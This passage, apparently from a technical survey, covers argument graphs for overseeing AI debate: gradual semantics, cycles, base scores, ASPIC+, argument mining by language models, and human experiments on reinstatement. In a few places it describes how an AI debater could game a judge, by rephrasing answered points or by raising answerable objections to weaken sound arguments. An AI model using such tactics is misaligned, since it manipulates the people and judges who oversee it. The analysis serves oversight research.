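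This matters for AI debate, since a debater whose arguments went straight into such a graph could gain by repeating a weak point in different words. One fix is to count only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, a rule that Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, calls top aggregation. This removes the benefit of repetition, but it also gives ten independent witnesses no more weight than one. Merging duplicates when building the graph seems better, though someone must judge which arguments are the same.

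### Principles for choosing a semantics

Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by listing properties that a sensible gradual semantics should have. *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2018) evaluates existing semantics against such a list, and later papers have added to it. Balance requires an argument to keep its base score when its attackers and supporters match in strength. It also requires two arguments with equal base scores, equally strong attackers and equally strong supporters to end up equally strong. Monotonicity requires that strengthening an attacker never raises its target's strength and that strengthening a supporter never lowers it. According to Yin and colleagues, all the commonly used aggregation and influence functions satisfy both properties.

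Duality requires attack and support to have mirror-image effects. In Potyka's test, one argument with a base score of 0.5 has an attacker, and another with the same base score has an equally strong supporter. Quadratic energy gives the attacked argument 0.30 and the supported one 0.70, and DF-QuAD gives them 0.10 and 0.90. A third method, the Euler-based semantics, gives 0.39 and 0.65, so the attack lowers the score by less than the equal support raises it. Duality therefore counts against the Euler-based semantics, but it doesn't help choose between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy in the loan dispute, because both satisfy all three principles and they reach opposite decisions.

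Stricter versions do separate the two. Strict monotonicity requires each additional attacker with a strength above 0 to make some difference. DF-QuAD fails this, because one attacker of strength 1 already brings the combined attack to 1, so further attackers add nothing. Papers can therefore seem to contradict each other. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) proves that DF-QuAD satisfies weak monotonicity, while *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) lists it as failing monotonicity.

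Under DF-QuAD, a single supporter of strength 1 brings an argument's combined support to 1, and no number of attackers can then push the argument below its base score. If a bank got one supporter of its refusal scored at 1, the refusal's strength would stay at 0.8 or higher unless the applicant weakened that supporter. Anyone using DF-QuAD for oversight should be very reluctant to allow base scores of exactly 1.

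Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve principles that Alfano and colleagues compare, but they object to how it treats closely matched attackers and supporters. An argument with a base score of 1 and two attackers of strength 1 has a final strength of 0.2. Adding a thousand attackers and a thousand supporters, all of strength 1, leaves it at 0.2, although the two sides are now almost evenly matched. Their own proposal divides by the total amount of attack and support, so the base score barely changes when the two sides are nearly equal. The behaviour they object to follows from a principle that Mossakowski and Neuhaus call Franklin, under which an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel and can both be deleted. Mossakowski and Neuhaus treat this principle as optional, a matter of philosophical taste.

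Alfano and colleagues also show how far apart the methods can be on a small graph. In their example, the claim that AI's effect on employment is uncertain has a base score of 0.5, one attacker of 0.9 and supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based semantics. (They report 0.62 for a fourth method, modelled on neural networks, but the formula they print for it gives 0.35.)

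Mossakowski and Neuhaus doubt that any one semantics will ever satisfy everybody. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues, writing about DF-QuAD's predecessor QuAD, go further and call the search for a universally best method of decision support ill-posed. They would compare methods in context, with help from the people who make the decisions. An easy precaution for oversight is to compute the result under both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. If the decision changes, as it does for the loan, the graph and the scores are not enough to determine it, and a person should look at it.

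### Cycles and convergence

On a graph without cycles, every modular semantics of this kind determines the strengths in a single pass, starting from the arguments with no incoming arrows, in time proportional to the size of the graph. A graph with cycles has no such starting point, so the usual procedure is to set each argument's strength to its base score, apply the formula to every argument at once, and repeat until the strengths stop changing.

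If all four arguments in the dispute about Leeds and Hull have a base score of 0.8, DF-QuAD gives the two witnesses' arguments, which attack each other, final strengths of 0.44 each. It gives r (the break had nothing to do with the job) 0.25 and s (the break should not count against the applicant) 0.60. Quadratic energy gives s 0.72. Both methods therefore accept s at a threshold of 0.5, whereas grounded semantics left it undecided. DF-QuAD reaches this result by treating the witnesses' arguments as two independent attacks on r, even though they contradict each other.

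If the same two witnesses have base scores of 1, their strengths never settle under DF-QuAD. Both start at 1, fall to 0 because each attacks the other, return to 1, and keep alternating. Potyka gives a two-argument graph on which DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both oscillate, and Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that no semantics based on sums can converge on every graph with this procedure. For this reason, *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) includes a special symbol for "undefined" among the possible strengths.

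Limiting how far an argument's strength can move from its base score can guarantee convergence, but it severely restricts how much other arguments can affect the result. Potyka shows that one combination with a general convergence guarantee, top aggregation with the Euler-based influence function, can never change a score by more than 0.25. Under that rule, a refusal with a base score of 0.8 would stay at 0.55 or above whatever the applicant said. The rule lacks what Potyka calls open-mindedness, the property that enough evidence can bring a strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

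Another approach keeps the formulas but moves each strength towards its new value continuously, rather than in one jump, at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. The two witnesses with base scores of 1 then both settle at 0.5. Yin and colleagues report that this has solved the problem in every known case of divergence, though the guarantees proved for cyclic graphs need strong assumptions. Yin and colleagues assume graphs without cycles when they study how to contest a result.

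### What a base score means

The definition of a base score does not specify where the number comes from. Potyka suggests using a source's track record. An expert who has been right five times and wrong twice would score $5/7$, or about 0.71. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, to allow for the short record, lowers this to 0.67. Adding ten of each instead gives 0.56. Other systems use votes, likes or film reviews, and many recent ones use ratings from a language model. Freedman and colleagues, who use such ratings, concede that they are quite subjective and that people would probably disagree widely about them.

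The formulas use all these sources in the same way, even though the sources measure different things. A track record estimates how often an expert is right, while a count of likes measures popularity.

Even the meaning of 0.5 is unclear. It is a natural score for an argument nobody knows anything about, and Potyka's software uses it as the default. But in both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, an argument has no effect only when its strength is 0. An attacker of strength 0.5 therefore weakens its target, and under DF-QuAD it halves the target's strength, lowering a from 0.8 to 0.4. An objection that is as likely to be wrong as right would overturn the refusal. *Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2016) argues that 0.5 would be a more convincing neutral value. Mossakowski and Neuhaus allow scales from −1 to 1, where 0 means undecided, but they leave open whether, on such a scale, support from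 a discredited argument should count against the argument it supports.

Base scores can be read exactly as probabilities under DF-QuAD when a graph has only attacks, has no cycles, and has no argument that attacks more than one other. If each argument in the loan dispute is sound with a probability equal to its base score, independently of the others, and the unsound arguments are deleted, then the probability that a belongs to the grounded extension of what remains is 0.307. This is also its strength under DF-QuAD. The probability and the strength agree on every such graph because an argument is accepted when it is sound and none of its attackers is accepted, and DF-QuAD multiplies the probabilities of these conditions. Quadratic energy has no such interpretation, and its value of 0.579 is not the probability of any event in this model.

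Outside that case, the probabilistic reading of DF-QuAD fails too. When two objections depend on the same reply, DF-QuAD gives 0.25, but the true probability is 0.5. Frameworks that compute probabilities of acceptance must consider every combination of arguments that might be sound. Alfano and colleagues note that the number of combinations can grow exponentially, while a gradual semantics usually needs only polynomial time.

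Strength also differs from probability in that it passes along an arrow in only one direction, as Potyka points out. If the bank found payroll records proving that the employer had sent the applicant on the course, it would have good reason to think the logged phone call was genuine. In the graph, the records would support b and raise its strength, but d would stay at 0.8 because no arrow leads to it.

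## Turning natural-language arguments into graphs

All the calculations so far began with an existing graph. The loan dispute was easy to draw as a graph because each of its four statements plainly answers the one before. Real disputes are messier, and researchers take two approaches to them. Structured argumentation uses logic to build arguments from premises and rules, and its definitions determine which arguments attack which. Argument mining extracts arguments from text, now usually with a language model.

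### Arguments built from premises and rules

The best-known structured framework is ASPIC+. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2018) divides the framework's premises into axioms, which nobody can attack, and ordinary premises, which are open to attack. Anyone who accepts the left side of a strict rule, written $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_n \to \psi$, must always accept $\psi$. If the rule is defeasible, written with $\Rightarrow$, they must accept $\psi$ only if there is no good reason not to. Each defeasible rule $r$ has a name $n(r)$, a statement meaning "rule $r$ applies here", so that people can argue about the rule itself.

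The smallest argument is a single premise. If a rule leads from the conclusions of several arguments to $\psi$, joining them with that rule gives a larger argument for $\psi$, and the smaller ones become its subarguments. Undermining targets an ordinary premise, rebutting targets the conclusion of a defeasible rule, and undercutting targets the name of such a rule. In each case, the attacker's final conclusion has to contradict the target. For example, "Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety doesn't fly" attacks "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies". If the speaker extends the penguin argument to conclude that Tweety has no wings, the longer argument doesn't attack the bird argument, because having no wings contradicts nothing in it.

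Preferences then decide which attacks succeed. Modgil and Prakken call a successful attack a defeat. With ordinary negation,

$$A \text{ defeats } B \iff A \text{ undercuts } B, \text{ or } A \text{ rebuts or undermines } B \text{ on a subargument } B' \text{ with } A \nprec B',$$

where $A \prec B'$ means that $B'$ is strictly preferred to $A$. Undercutters ignore preferences because each one is already a reason for not using the rule. The defeats become the arrows of an ordinary argument graph, and Dung's semantics does the rest.

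Assumption-based argumentation is simpler because all its rules are strict and all uncertainty is in the assumptions. The only way to attack an argument is to derive the contrary of one of its assumptions. For example, "A break interrupts employment" becomes a strict rule with an added assumption that the break is ordinary. Modgil and Prakken treat the approach as a special case of ASPIC+.

### The loan arguments rebuilt

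Argument a, the case for refusal, looks like this in ASPIC+:

- $A_1$: The applicant took a career break. (axiom, since nobody disputes it)
- $A_2$: $A_1 \Rightarrow$ employment was not continuous. (rule $r_1$)
- $A_3$: $A_2 \Rightarrow$ refuse the loan. (rule $r_2$)

Argument b, the applicant's objection, becomes:

- $B_1$: A letter in the employer's name says that the employer asked for the training. (axiom)
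- $B_2$: $B_1 \Rightarrow$ the employer asked for the training. (rule $r_3$)
- $B_3$: $B_2 \Rightarrow$ rule $r_1$ does not apply to this break. (rule $r_4$)

On this reading, b undercuts a at its first step, and c, the complaint about the missing signature, undercuts b at $r_3$. The bare graph has an arrow from c to b but doesn't show which part of b it attacks. That matters if payroll records also prove that the employer arranged the training. Given a rule for such records, the framework produces a second version of b that rests on them, which c doesn't attack. With only the bare graph, someone would have to notice this and add the second version by hand.

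The applicant's words, "it should not count", also allow another reading. They could mean that employment was continuous after all. In that case $B_3$ concludes "employment was continuous", which rebuts $A_2$, and $A_2$ rebuts $B_3$ in return. The result now depends on how the bank ranks the last rule on each side. The phone call still defeats c, so the grounded verdicts are:

| Reading of b | Bank's ranking | Verdict on the refusal |
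|---|---|---|
| "The rule about breaks does not apply" | makes no difference | rejected |
| "Employment was continuous" | $r_4$ above $r_1$ | rejected |
| "Employment was continuous" | neither above the other | undecided |
| "Employment was continuous" | $r_1$ above $r_4$ | accepted |

One English sentence is compatible with every possible verdict. Even a ranking of rules may not settle the verdict, because an argument may contain several rules. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules, while the weakest-link principle considers every rule in the argument. If the bank ranks $r_4$ above $r_1$ but trusts letters less than either, b wins under last-link and can lose under weakest-link.

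### Rationality postulates

Once arguments have conclusions, one can ask whether the accepted conclusions make sense together. Caminada and Amgoud studied this question for systems built on strict and defeasible rules in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, and the resulting conditions are known as rationality postulates. The survey chapter *Rationality Postulates* examines three. Direct consistency means that no two accepted conclusions contradict each other. Closure means that if the accepted conclusions include everything on the left side of a strict rule, they also include the right side. Indirect consistency means that applying strict rules to the accepted conclusions never leads to a contradiction. Dung's definitions can't guarantee these properties because they don't represent the conclusions of arguments.

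The earlier example of the two witnesses shows how easily a rule set can break the postulates. One witness says the applicant was in Leeds and the other says Hull, and both claims are defeasible. Suppose the bank writes two strict rules, that anyone in Leeds is in West Yorkshire and that anyone in Hull is not, but forgets to add that a person can't be in both cities. The two arguments end in "in West Yorkshire" and "not in West Yorkshire". Because both conclusions come from strict rules, neither can be rebutted, so there are no attacks and every semantics accepts both arguments.

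The usual repair is transposition, which adds the contrapositive of each strict rule. For the rule from "in Leeds" to "in West Yorkshire", it adds a rule from "not in West Yorkshire" to "not in Leeds". The Hull argument can now be extended to conclude "not in Leeds", which rebuts the first witness, and the Leeds argument can be extended in the same way to rebut the second. Both arguments are then undecided under grounded semantics, as they should be. *On the links between argumentation-based reasoning and nonmonotonic reasoning* (2017) lists closure under transposition as a requirement for ASPIC+ to satisfy the postulates.

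The postulates guarantee coherence but not truth, and satisfying them takes skill. A Netherlands Police system for online fraud complaints uses no strict rules. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, explain that this makes it easier for police staff with no background in argumentation to write and adapt the rules, whereas strict rules would require an expert.

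### Whether the bare graph misleads

Modgil and Prakken claim that modeling preferences properly requires looking at the structure of arguments, and the loan dispute supports this. Suppose b is a rebuttal and the bank ranks its lending policy $r_2$ highest, followed by $r_4$ and then $r_1$. If whole arguments are compared by their last rules, a outranks b, so b's attack on a fails and the refusal stands. But the refusal rests on $A_2$, the claim that employment was not continuous, and b outranks $A_2$. The bank would accept that the applicant was continuously employed while refusing the loan for lack of continuous employment. ASPIC+ avoids this by comparing b with the part of a that b attacks.

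Support causes similar problems. Prakken, in *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates*, extends the Nixon example. John argues that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Mary supports John by arguing that Nixon was a Quaker because he regularly attended a Quaker church. Bob answers that Nixon only went to please his wife. This defeats Mary's argument, but it is unclear what should happen to John's. If John's argument is unaffected, Mary's support was meaningless. If it is always defeated too, it fails because of a flaw in support it may not have needed. The sensible answer depends on whether the person evaluating the debate would have accepted "Nixon was a Quaker" without Mary's argument, and a support arrow between two nodes cannot record that. Prakken therefore starts with both John's argument and a combined version that includes Mary's, and the evaluator's view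 of the premise determines which one counts.

*Rationality Postulates* gives the reply that Dung's arguments do have internal structure, which the theory only sets aside. ASPIC+ works this way, using the structure to determine which arguments attack which and then computing on the graph alone. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but problems arise when a system identifies attacks or ranks arguments without examining their structure, as many recent systems do when they ask a language model directly which statements attack which.

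Structure also raises a difficulty in debates because debaters don't share a set of rules. If one debater argues from p to q, and the other from s to q and then to t, a program that pools their rules can produce an argument from p to t that, as Prakken points out, neither debater made.

### Schemes and critical questions

Few people will write their disputes as rules. An argumentation scheme is easier to use. It is a template for a common kind of everyday argument, with a list of critical questions that anyone may ask about an argument of that kind. The philosopher Douglas Walton collected dozens of schemes, including one for arguments that rely on a source in a position to know. In rough form, it says that if a source is in a position to know whether A is true, and the source says that A is true, then presumably A is true. The critical questions are whether the source is in a position to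 know, whether it is honest, and whether it said that A is true.

The employer's letter fits the template, and c amounts to the last question, because an unsigned letter may not come from the employer. The phone call also fits, so the same question applies. Asking whether the employer really made the call leads to checking the number, which is the missing attack that nobody in the original dispute had a reason to raise. Schemes are useful to an overseer mainly because they make the search for missing attacks routine, though the lists of questions are incomplete and somebody has to recognise the scheme first.

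Modgil and Prakken note that a defeasible rule can express an argumentation scheme. An unfavorable answer to one of the scheme's critical questions then becomes an attack. For example, "the employer never said so" undermines a premise, and "the employer is lying to help a friend" undercuts the inference from the employer's statement to its truth.

### From sentences to arrows

The first step in argument mining is to find the stretches of text that are arguments. *ArgBench* (2026), a large collection of test sets for language models, simplifies this step by assuming that each unit is one sentence. But one sentence can contain both a premise and a conclusion, as in the applicant's "The break was training the employer asked for, so it should not count". Splitting sentences into smaller units can misattribute claims. If the applicant writes "The bank says the letter is unsigned, but I have the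 signed original", a program that extracts "the letter is unsigned" attributes to the applicant a claim they are denying.

People also leave out what they expect others to fill in. Argument a rests on the unstated premise that a career break interrupts employment, which b disputes. Without that premise, b looks like agreement, since both sides say there was a break. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) lists implicit premises among the things that make argument classification harder than benchmark tasks with clear rules. Panisson and Trajano have language models reconstruct the missing parts using argumentation schemes, whose slots show what is absent. But several premises usually fit, and whoever supplies one influences who wins, because "every break interrupts employment" is much easier to refute than "long breaks usually interrupt employment".

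The next step is to decide whether one statement attacks another, supports it or has no relation to it. Statement d, that the employer confirmed the letter by phone, contains no negative word and mentions the same letter as c, so a careless reader could mistake its attack on c for support. Indirect relations are a subtler problem. Statement c attacks b, which attacks a, so c loosely supports a. A program that records every such relation adds arrows for c supporting a, d supporting b, and d attacking a. With the base scores used earlier, DF-QuAD then gives the refusal a strength of 0.11 instead of 0.31, because the phone call now counts three times.

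Finally, the same point may appear several times in different words. Suppose the bank complains about the missing signature twice, and the program treats the complaints as two arguments but records d as attacking only one. The other copy has no attacker, so it defeats b and the refusal stands. A debater could exploit this by rephrasing a point that the opponent has already answered. The program can also make the opposite mistake and merge different points. If it combines "the letter is unsigned" and "the letter doesn't say when the training took place" into one argument about a defective letter, the phone call seems to answer both, though it answers only the first.

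### How well people and models do it

People disagree about these choices too. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with a coefficient that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On Stab and Gurevych's persuasive student essays, a standard test set, annotators reached roughly 0.7 for both support and attack. Peldszus and Stede obtained about 0.8 from trained annotators on very short texts, but only about 0.4 from a class of students. Those texts were fairly orderly. A transcript in which two parties talk past each other is probably harder to annotate, and parts of it may have no single correct graph.

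Researchers usually score models by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the right items and adds few wrong ones. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) reports 0.81 for sorting pairs into support, attack and neutral on AMT, a collection of short argumentative texts. A small model with 500 million parameters reached 0.79, close to GPT-4.1. For comparison, the paper cites 0.747 for LLaMA-3-70B on AbstRCT, a collection of abstracts of medical trials. Late-2026 models are much stronger in general, so these figures may understate what models can now do.

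The figures overstate how well a program would do on a real document. In the AMT test, humans had already marked where each argument began and ended. Only about 40% of the test pairs were neutral, whereas most pairs in a real document have no direct relation. Fifty statements form 1,225 pairs. If 50 of those pairs are truly related and a program wrongly links one in ten of the rest, it adds about 118 false arrows, more than twice the number of real ones.

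An affected person may also want to know why an arrow is there. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models now give the best results on standard test sets, but that why they assigned a particular relation is hard to trace. An applicant contesting the arrow from c to b would get little help from such a model.

When the text is explicit, models can try to extract a full structured argument, with its premises and rules. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 problems in ASPIC+. One of its twelve tasks is to turn a description in controlled English into working premises and rules, and almost all the others are purely symbolic. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of all problems completely, and the runner-up solved 62.9%. The tests did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Finding exactly where an argument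 fails and what defeats it was among the hardest tasks. On that task, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 93.6 out of 100 for partial correctness but got 57.5% of the answers entirely right. In a long chain of attacks, a mostly correct answer may still give the wrong verdict.

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, using the solver's verdict as the reward. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on tasks that call for new arguments or other changes to a theory, but only from 16.4% to 26.6% on tasks that call for analysing an existing theory. If that pattern holds more widely, such training would improve debaters faster than it improves judges.

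The symbolic half is far more reliable. Two independently written engines agreed on every verdict across 11,400 evaluations. This reliability is the reason for hybrid systems such as LLM-ASPIC+. Deveci and colleagues describe it as a system in which a language model does the grounding and reasoning and an ASPIC+ component resolves the conflicts. The symbolic engine can't, however, correct a rule that the language model misread.

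### Two systems that build their own graphs

In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) turn raw debate text into a database that users can query. They call the database fuzzy because each argument, attack and support has a degree between 0 and 1. A fine-tuned model identifies the arguments, with a reported F1 of 0.92. For everything else, they use a small general model, Qwen2.5 7B, on ten short debates they wrote for the purpose, each with about ten arguments.

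The base scores combine a rating that the model gives when asked, $\tau^p_i$, with a measure of how predictable the wording was:

$$\tau_i = \tau^p_i \, (1 + \bar\mu_i - \bar\mu_{\text{avg}}),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Here $\bar\mu_i$ runs from 0 for the least predictable argument in the debate to 1 for the most predictable, and $\bar\mu_{\text{avg}}$ is the average. This does spread the scores out, which was the aim: across the ten debates their standard deviation averaged 0.25, against 0.11 for the model's own ratings. But predictable wording is not the same as a good reason. In a debate on carbon taxes, an appeal to the economic reality facing the people of Birmingham dropped from 0.9 to 0.40. A statement beginning "We have clearly stated", about spending the revenue on renewable energy, rose from 0.8 to 1. Language models generally find repeated text easier to predict, so the formula may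 well reward repetition.

The model assigns each pair of arguments probabilities for attack, support and unrelated. If attack or support has a probability $p$ above 0.5, the graph gets an arrow with weight $2p - 1$. Only a later argument can attack or support an earlier one. This rules out cycles but gives the last speaker an advantage, because when two witnesses contradict each other, the second attacks the first and never the reverse.

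On the ten debates, this method labelled 45.6% of pairs as attacks and 34.7% as supports. Asking the same model directly for its answer reversed the balance on the same text, giving 32.6% attacks and 45.6% supports. Alfano and colleagues prefer their method because 7% of its attacks were by speakers on their own side, against 18% with direct prompting. This check is reasonable but weak, since the model's input shows who said what and it could pass by marking opponents as attackers. They did not compare the relations with human labels. Both methods labelled about four pairs in five as related, which suggests that many of the arrows are indirect relations of the kind that count the phone call three times.

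*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) uses argument graphs in a memory system for an AI agent that helps a team negotiate with a client. Three copies of a language model record the same events from the standpoints of client relationships, risk and finance. When a question arrives, each copy proposes an interpretation and may attack another's by claiming that its framing would mislead the person asking. The system then computes the grounded extension of the resulting graph.

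| Question | Attacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Was the concession a good decision? | 0 | all three |
| Should we extend similar terms to the subsidiary? | 2 | risk, finance |
| What is our current risk exposure? | 3 | risk |
| How should we prepare for the quarterly review? | 6 | none |

Sadowski and Chudziak see this variation as a strength, because a framing can mislead for one question and not for another. If they are right, the graph has to be redrawn for each question. But variation is not evidence that the attacks were right. The zero for the question about the concession is suspicious, because elsewhere the paper uses a very similar question, whether the Meridian renewal was a success, as its example of one on which the perspectives give incompatible answers. Sadowski and Chudziak describe the construction of the graph as heuristic and dependent on the prompt, and they don't claim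 that the system works better than simpler ones.

### What a wrong arrow does

Suppose a mining program finds all four arguments in the loan dispute but misses that d attacks c. The verdict on the refusal flips, as it did when d was removed, even though d, the phone call, is still in the graph and accepted. Mistaking the attack for support is worse, because DF-QuAD then gives the refusal a strength of 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the attack is missing.

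Under grounded semantics, losing an arrow from a rejected argument never changes a verdict, because rejected arguments neither defeat nor defend anything. The program could miss c's attack on b without changing the outcome. In a graph without cycles, losing an arrow from an accepted argument is also harmless if the target has another accepted attacker. Otherwise, the target goes from rejected to accepted, which can change the verdicts on the arguments it attacks and on others further along.

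So the fragile graphs are long single chains, where each rejected argument has just one accepted attacker. Suppose a program finds each real attack with a probability of 0.8, independently, and adds no false ones. It correctly rejects the refusal in the loan dispute 67% of the time. For a chain of ten arguments, the figure falls to 50%. With two separate unanswered objections to the refusal, it would be 96%. The fragility of long chains is a problem for AI debate, because the judge follows a single line of objections and replies to its end.

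The memory system's graphs differ in how much a missing attack matters. In the graph with two attacks, both target the relationship view, so losing either one doesn't change which views are accepted. In the graph with six, every view has two attackers, so the grounded extension stays empty after any single loss. The graph with three attacks is fragile. If the risk view's attack on the relationship view is missing, the relationship view becomes accepted, because its only other attacker, the finance view, is itself rejected.

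Cycles are another weakness. If two arguments attack each other and the program records only one of the attacks, a question that should stay undecided gets a definite answer.

Odekerken and colleagues study a related property called stability. A verdict is stable if no further information can change it. Their method deals with facts that are still unknown rather than with doubtful arrows, and checking stability is coNP-complete. Testing one arrow at a time takes much less computation, because the grounded extension is quick to recompute. A program can remove each existing arrow and add each absent one in turn, then show a person those that change the verdict. In the loan graph without d's attack on c, the program left out ten possible arrows between different arguments. Adding any one of five of them would change the verdict on the refusal, including the arrow from the phone call to the complaint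 about the signature.

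## Do people and language models judge arguments as the semantics do?

A formal verdict can help an overseer by standing in for careful people's judgement, if it predicts what they would conclude, or by correcting their judgement, if it is better. Studies that test whether the semantics predicts people's conclusions apply a descriptive standard, so disagreement counts against the semantics. Disagreement counts against the people when a study applies a normative standard and uses the semantics to assess their judgement. Many experiments collect the same data for either purpose, so readers need to know which standard the researchers had in mind to interpret the results.

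### Whether an answered objection leaves a mark

In the earliest experiment, which was descriptive, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) approached twenty people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai (*Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*). One of the six argument sets starts with the argument that the battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt. A second argument attacks the first: the battery was changed today, so it works. A third attacks the second: the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. Participants rated the first conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) after each step.

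In a study by Rahwan and colleagues, people rated an argument alone, after an attack on it, and after a reply that defeated the attack. The average ratings were 5.9, 4.0 and 5.2, so the reply restored only about two thirds of the loss. All of Dung's semantics fully restore an argument whose only attacker is defeated, a pattern called reinstatement. A second study with 47 people found the same partial recovery in a case of floating acceptance, where two replies defeat the attacker but contradict each other. Rahwan and colleagues count that result in favour of preferred semantics, since grounded semantics would leave the first argument undecided.

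People's ratings of an argument recover only partly when a reply answers an objection to it, and this finding is robust. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, recruited 130 people for each of three online experiments. In the first, the average rating fell from 5.61 for the argument alone to 5.21 after the objection and reply. Perhaps an objection reminds people of others that nobody has answered, in which case showing all three arguments at once might help. Doing so did not improve the rating, which averaged 5.12. Telling participants in advance how such arguments could fail raised both ratings, but the gap between them remained.

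Gradual semantics predict that an attacked argument recovers only partly when the reply to its attacker is less than fully effective. A separate group of 18 people rated the attackers' conclusions at 5.1 alone and 4.1 once attacked. With the seven-point scale mapped onto the range from 0 to 1, DF-QuAD uses these ratings to predict 2.6 for the attacked argument and 3.4 for the reinstated one. Quadratic energy predicts 4.3 and 4.9, much closer to the observed ratings of 4.0 and 5.2. The comparison is rough, because participants rated their belief in a conclusion and the formulas compute the strength of an argument.

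If an objection still makes an argument less convincing after a good answer, a debater can weaken a sound argument by raising objections that it knows to be answerable. Rahwan and colleagues conclude that software that argues with people may do better to avoid topics that could reveal an objection, even when it has a counterargument ready. An overseer, however, would want the objection raised and answered.

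### Participants who see a different graph

These experiments show that people depart from Dung's semantics only if the participants had the intended graph in mind. Cramer and Guillaume (2018) tested this with two pilot studies in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*. They inferred which attacks 27 students saw from the arguments each student accepted, and they asked 14 researchers in formal argumentation to identify the attacks directly. Rahwan and colleagues had intended some attacks to be one-way, but only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts read them that way. Most saw attacks in both directions.

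The car battery example shows why. "The battery works" and "the battery is not working" contradict each other. If the closed-garage and new-battery arguments also attack each other, grounded semantics leaves all three arguments undecided, and a participant who gives the first one a lower rating agrees with that semantics. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues suspect the same problem in a study by Rosenfeld and Kraus, who treated "we can't afford an SUV" as a one-way attack on "we should buy an SUV".

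Participants also add premises of their own. In one set of arguments that Cramer and Guillaume based on news reports, the main claim was that Donald Trump had shot a lion. Every standard semantics accepted the argument for it, but only 40% of participants did, and another 40% rejected it. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) reports two similar findings from other studies. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren tested a structured framework with preferences and found that people agreed with it in most cases but deviated significantly in others, seemingly because of implicit knowledge. Polberg and Hunter, who tested frameworks with support and degrees of belief, observed that people use their personal knowledge to judge arguments.

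Such knowledge corresponds to an argument or base score that the designers left out of the graph. An overseer has the same difficulty telling whether a judge who rejects the computed verdict is reasoning badly or knows something that isn't in the graph.

### Which semantics people come closest to

For their main experiment in 2018, Cramer and Guillaume used only argument sets that the pilot participants had mostly read as intended. Working alone, 130 students in Luxembourg judged each argument. They then discussed it in small groups and judged it again. This experiment also tested how well the semantics described people's judgments. Grounded and preferred semantics disagree about two arguments in the case of floating acceptance. On those two, the students' final answers matched preferred semantics 100% of the time for scientific topics, 97.5% for topics about a calculation tool and 67.5%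 for news. The corresponding figures for grounded semantics were 0%, 2.5% and 27.5%.

The content of the arguments may explain much of this. In the scientific set, one of the two conflicting replies calls amylase a biologically active enzyme and the other calls it a biologically inactive one, so both say that it is an enzyme, which is the point at issue. Students could accept that shared claim without thinking about the arrows, just as the bank might accept what the witnesses who named Leeds and Hull agree on.

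The next experiment removed most of this background knowledge. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, asked 61 students to imagine an island where some inhabitants lie about buried treasure. Each argument reported what one islander said about a treasure and, often, which other islander not to trust. The twelve graphs contained 60 arguments in total, and students saw a drawing of each graph beside the text.

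| Semantics | Agreement with students' answers |
|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% |
| Grounded | 75.0% |
| Preferred | 68.4% |
| Stage2 | 68.4% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% |
| Stage | 62.8% |

CF2 works through a graph one cluster at a time, where a cluster is a set of arguments connected in cycles. Within each cluster, it accepts any conflict-free set that can't be enlarged without creating a conflict, even if the set can't defend itself. If three witnesses accuse each other in a circle, CF2 gives three extensions, each accepting a different witness, so every extension rejects an argument that all three attack. Preferred semantics leaves that argument undecided.

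The result for grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks, because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. Someone who ticked "undecided" every time would agree with it on 80% of them. Cramer and Guillaume therefore looked separately at 27 students who answered coherently but disagreed with grounded semantics at least once. For this group, CF2 scored 79.8% and grounded semantics 73.1%. The lower score for grounded semantics is unsurprising, since these students were selected for disagreeing with it, but CF2 also beat preferred semantics, which scored 73.7%.

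The instructions also gave students part of the answer, by telling them to trust an islander unless they had good reason not to and by showing them that two arguments attacking each other should both be undecided. So the experiment tests how people extend a rule they have just learnt more than how they argue unprompted.

CF2 matches human judgments well, but Cramer and Guillaume point out that in structured frameworks such as ASPIC+ it can violate closure under strict rules, one of the rationality postulates. In *SCF2*, Cramer and van der Torre (2019) propose a variant of CF2 that satisfies two principles they consider rational, and cite the experimental findings as further support.

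### Drawing the graph

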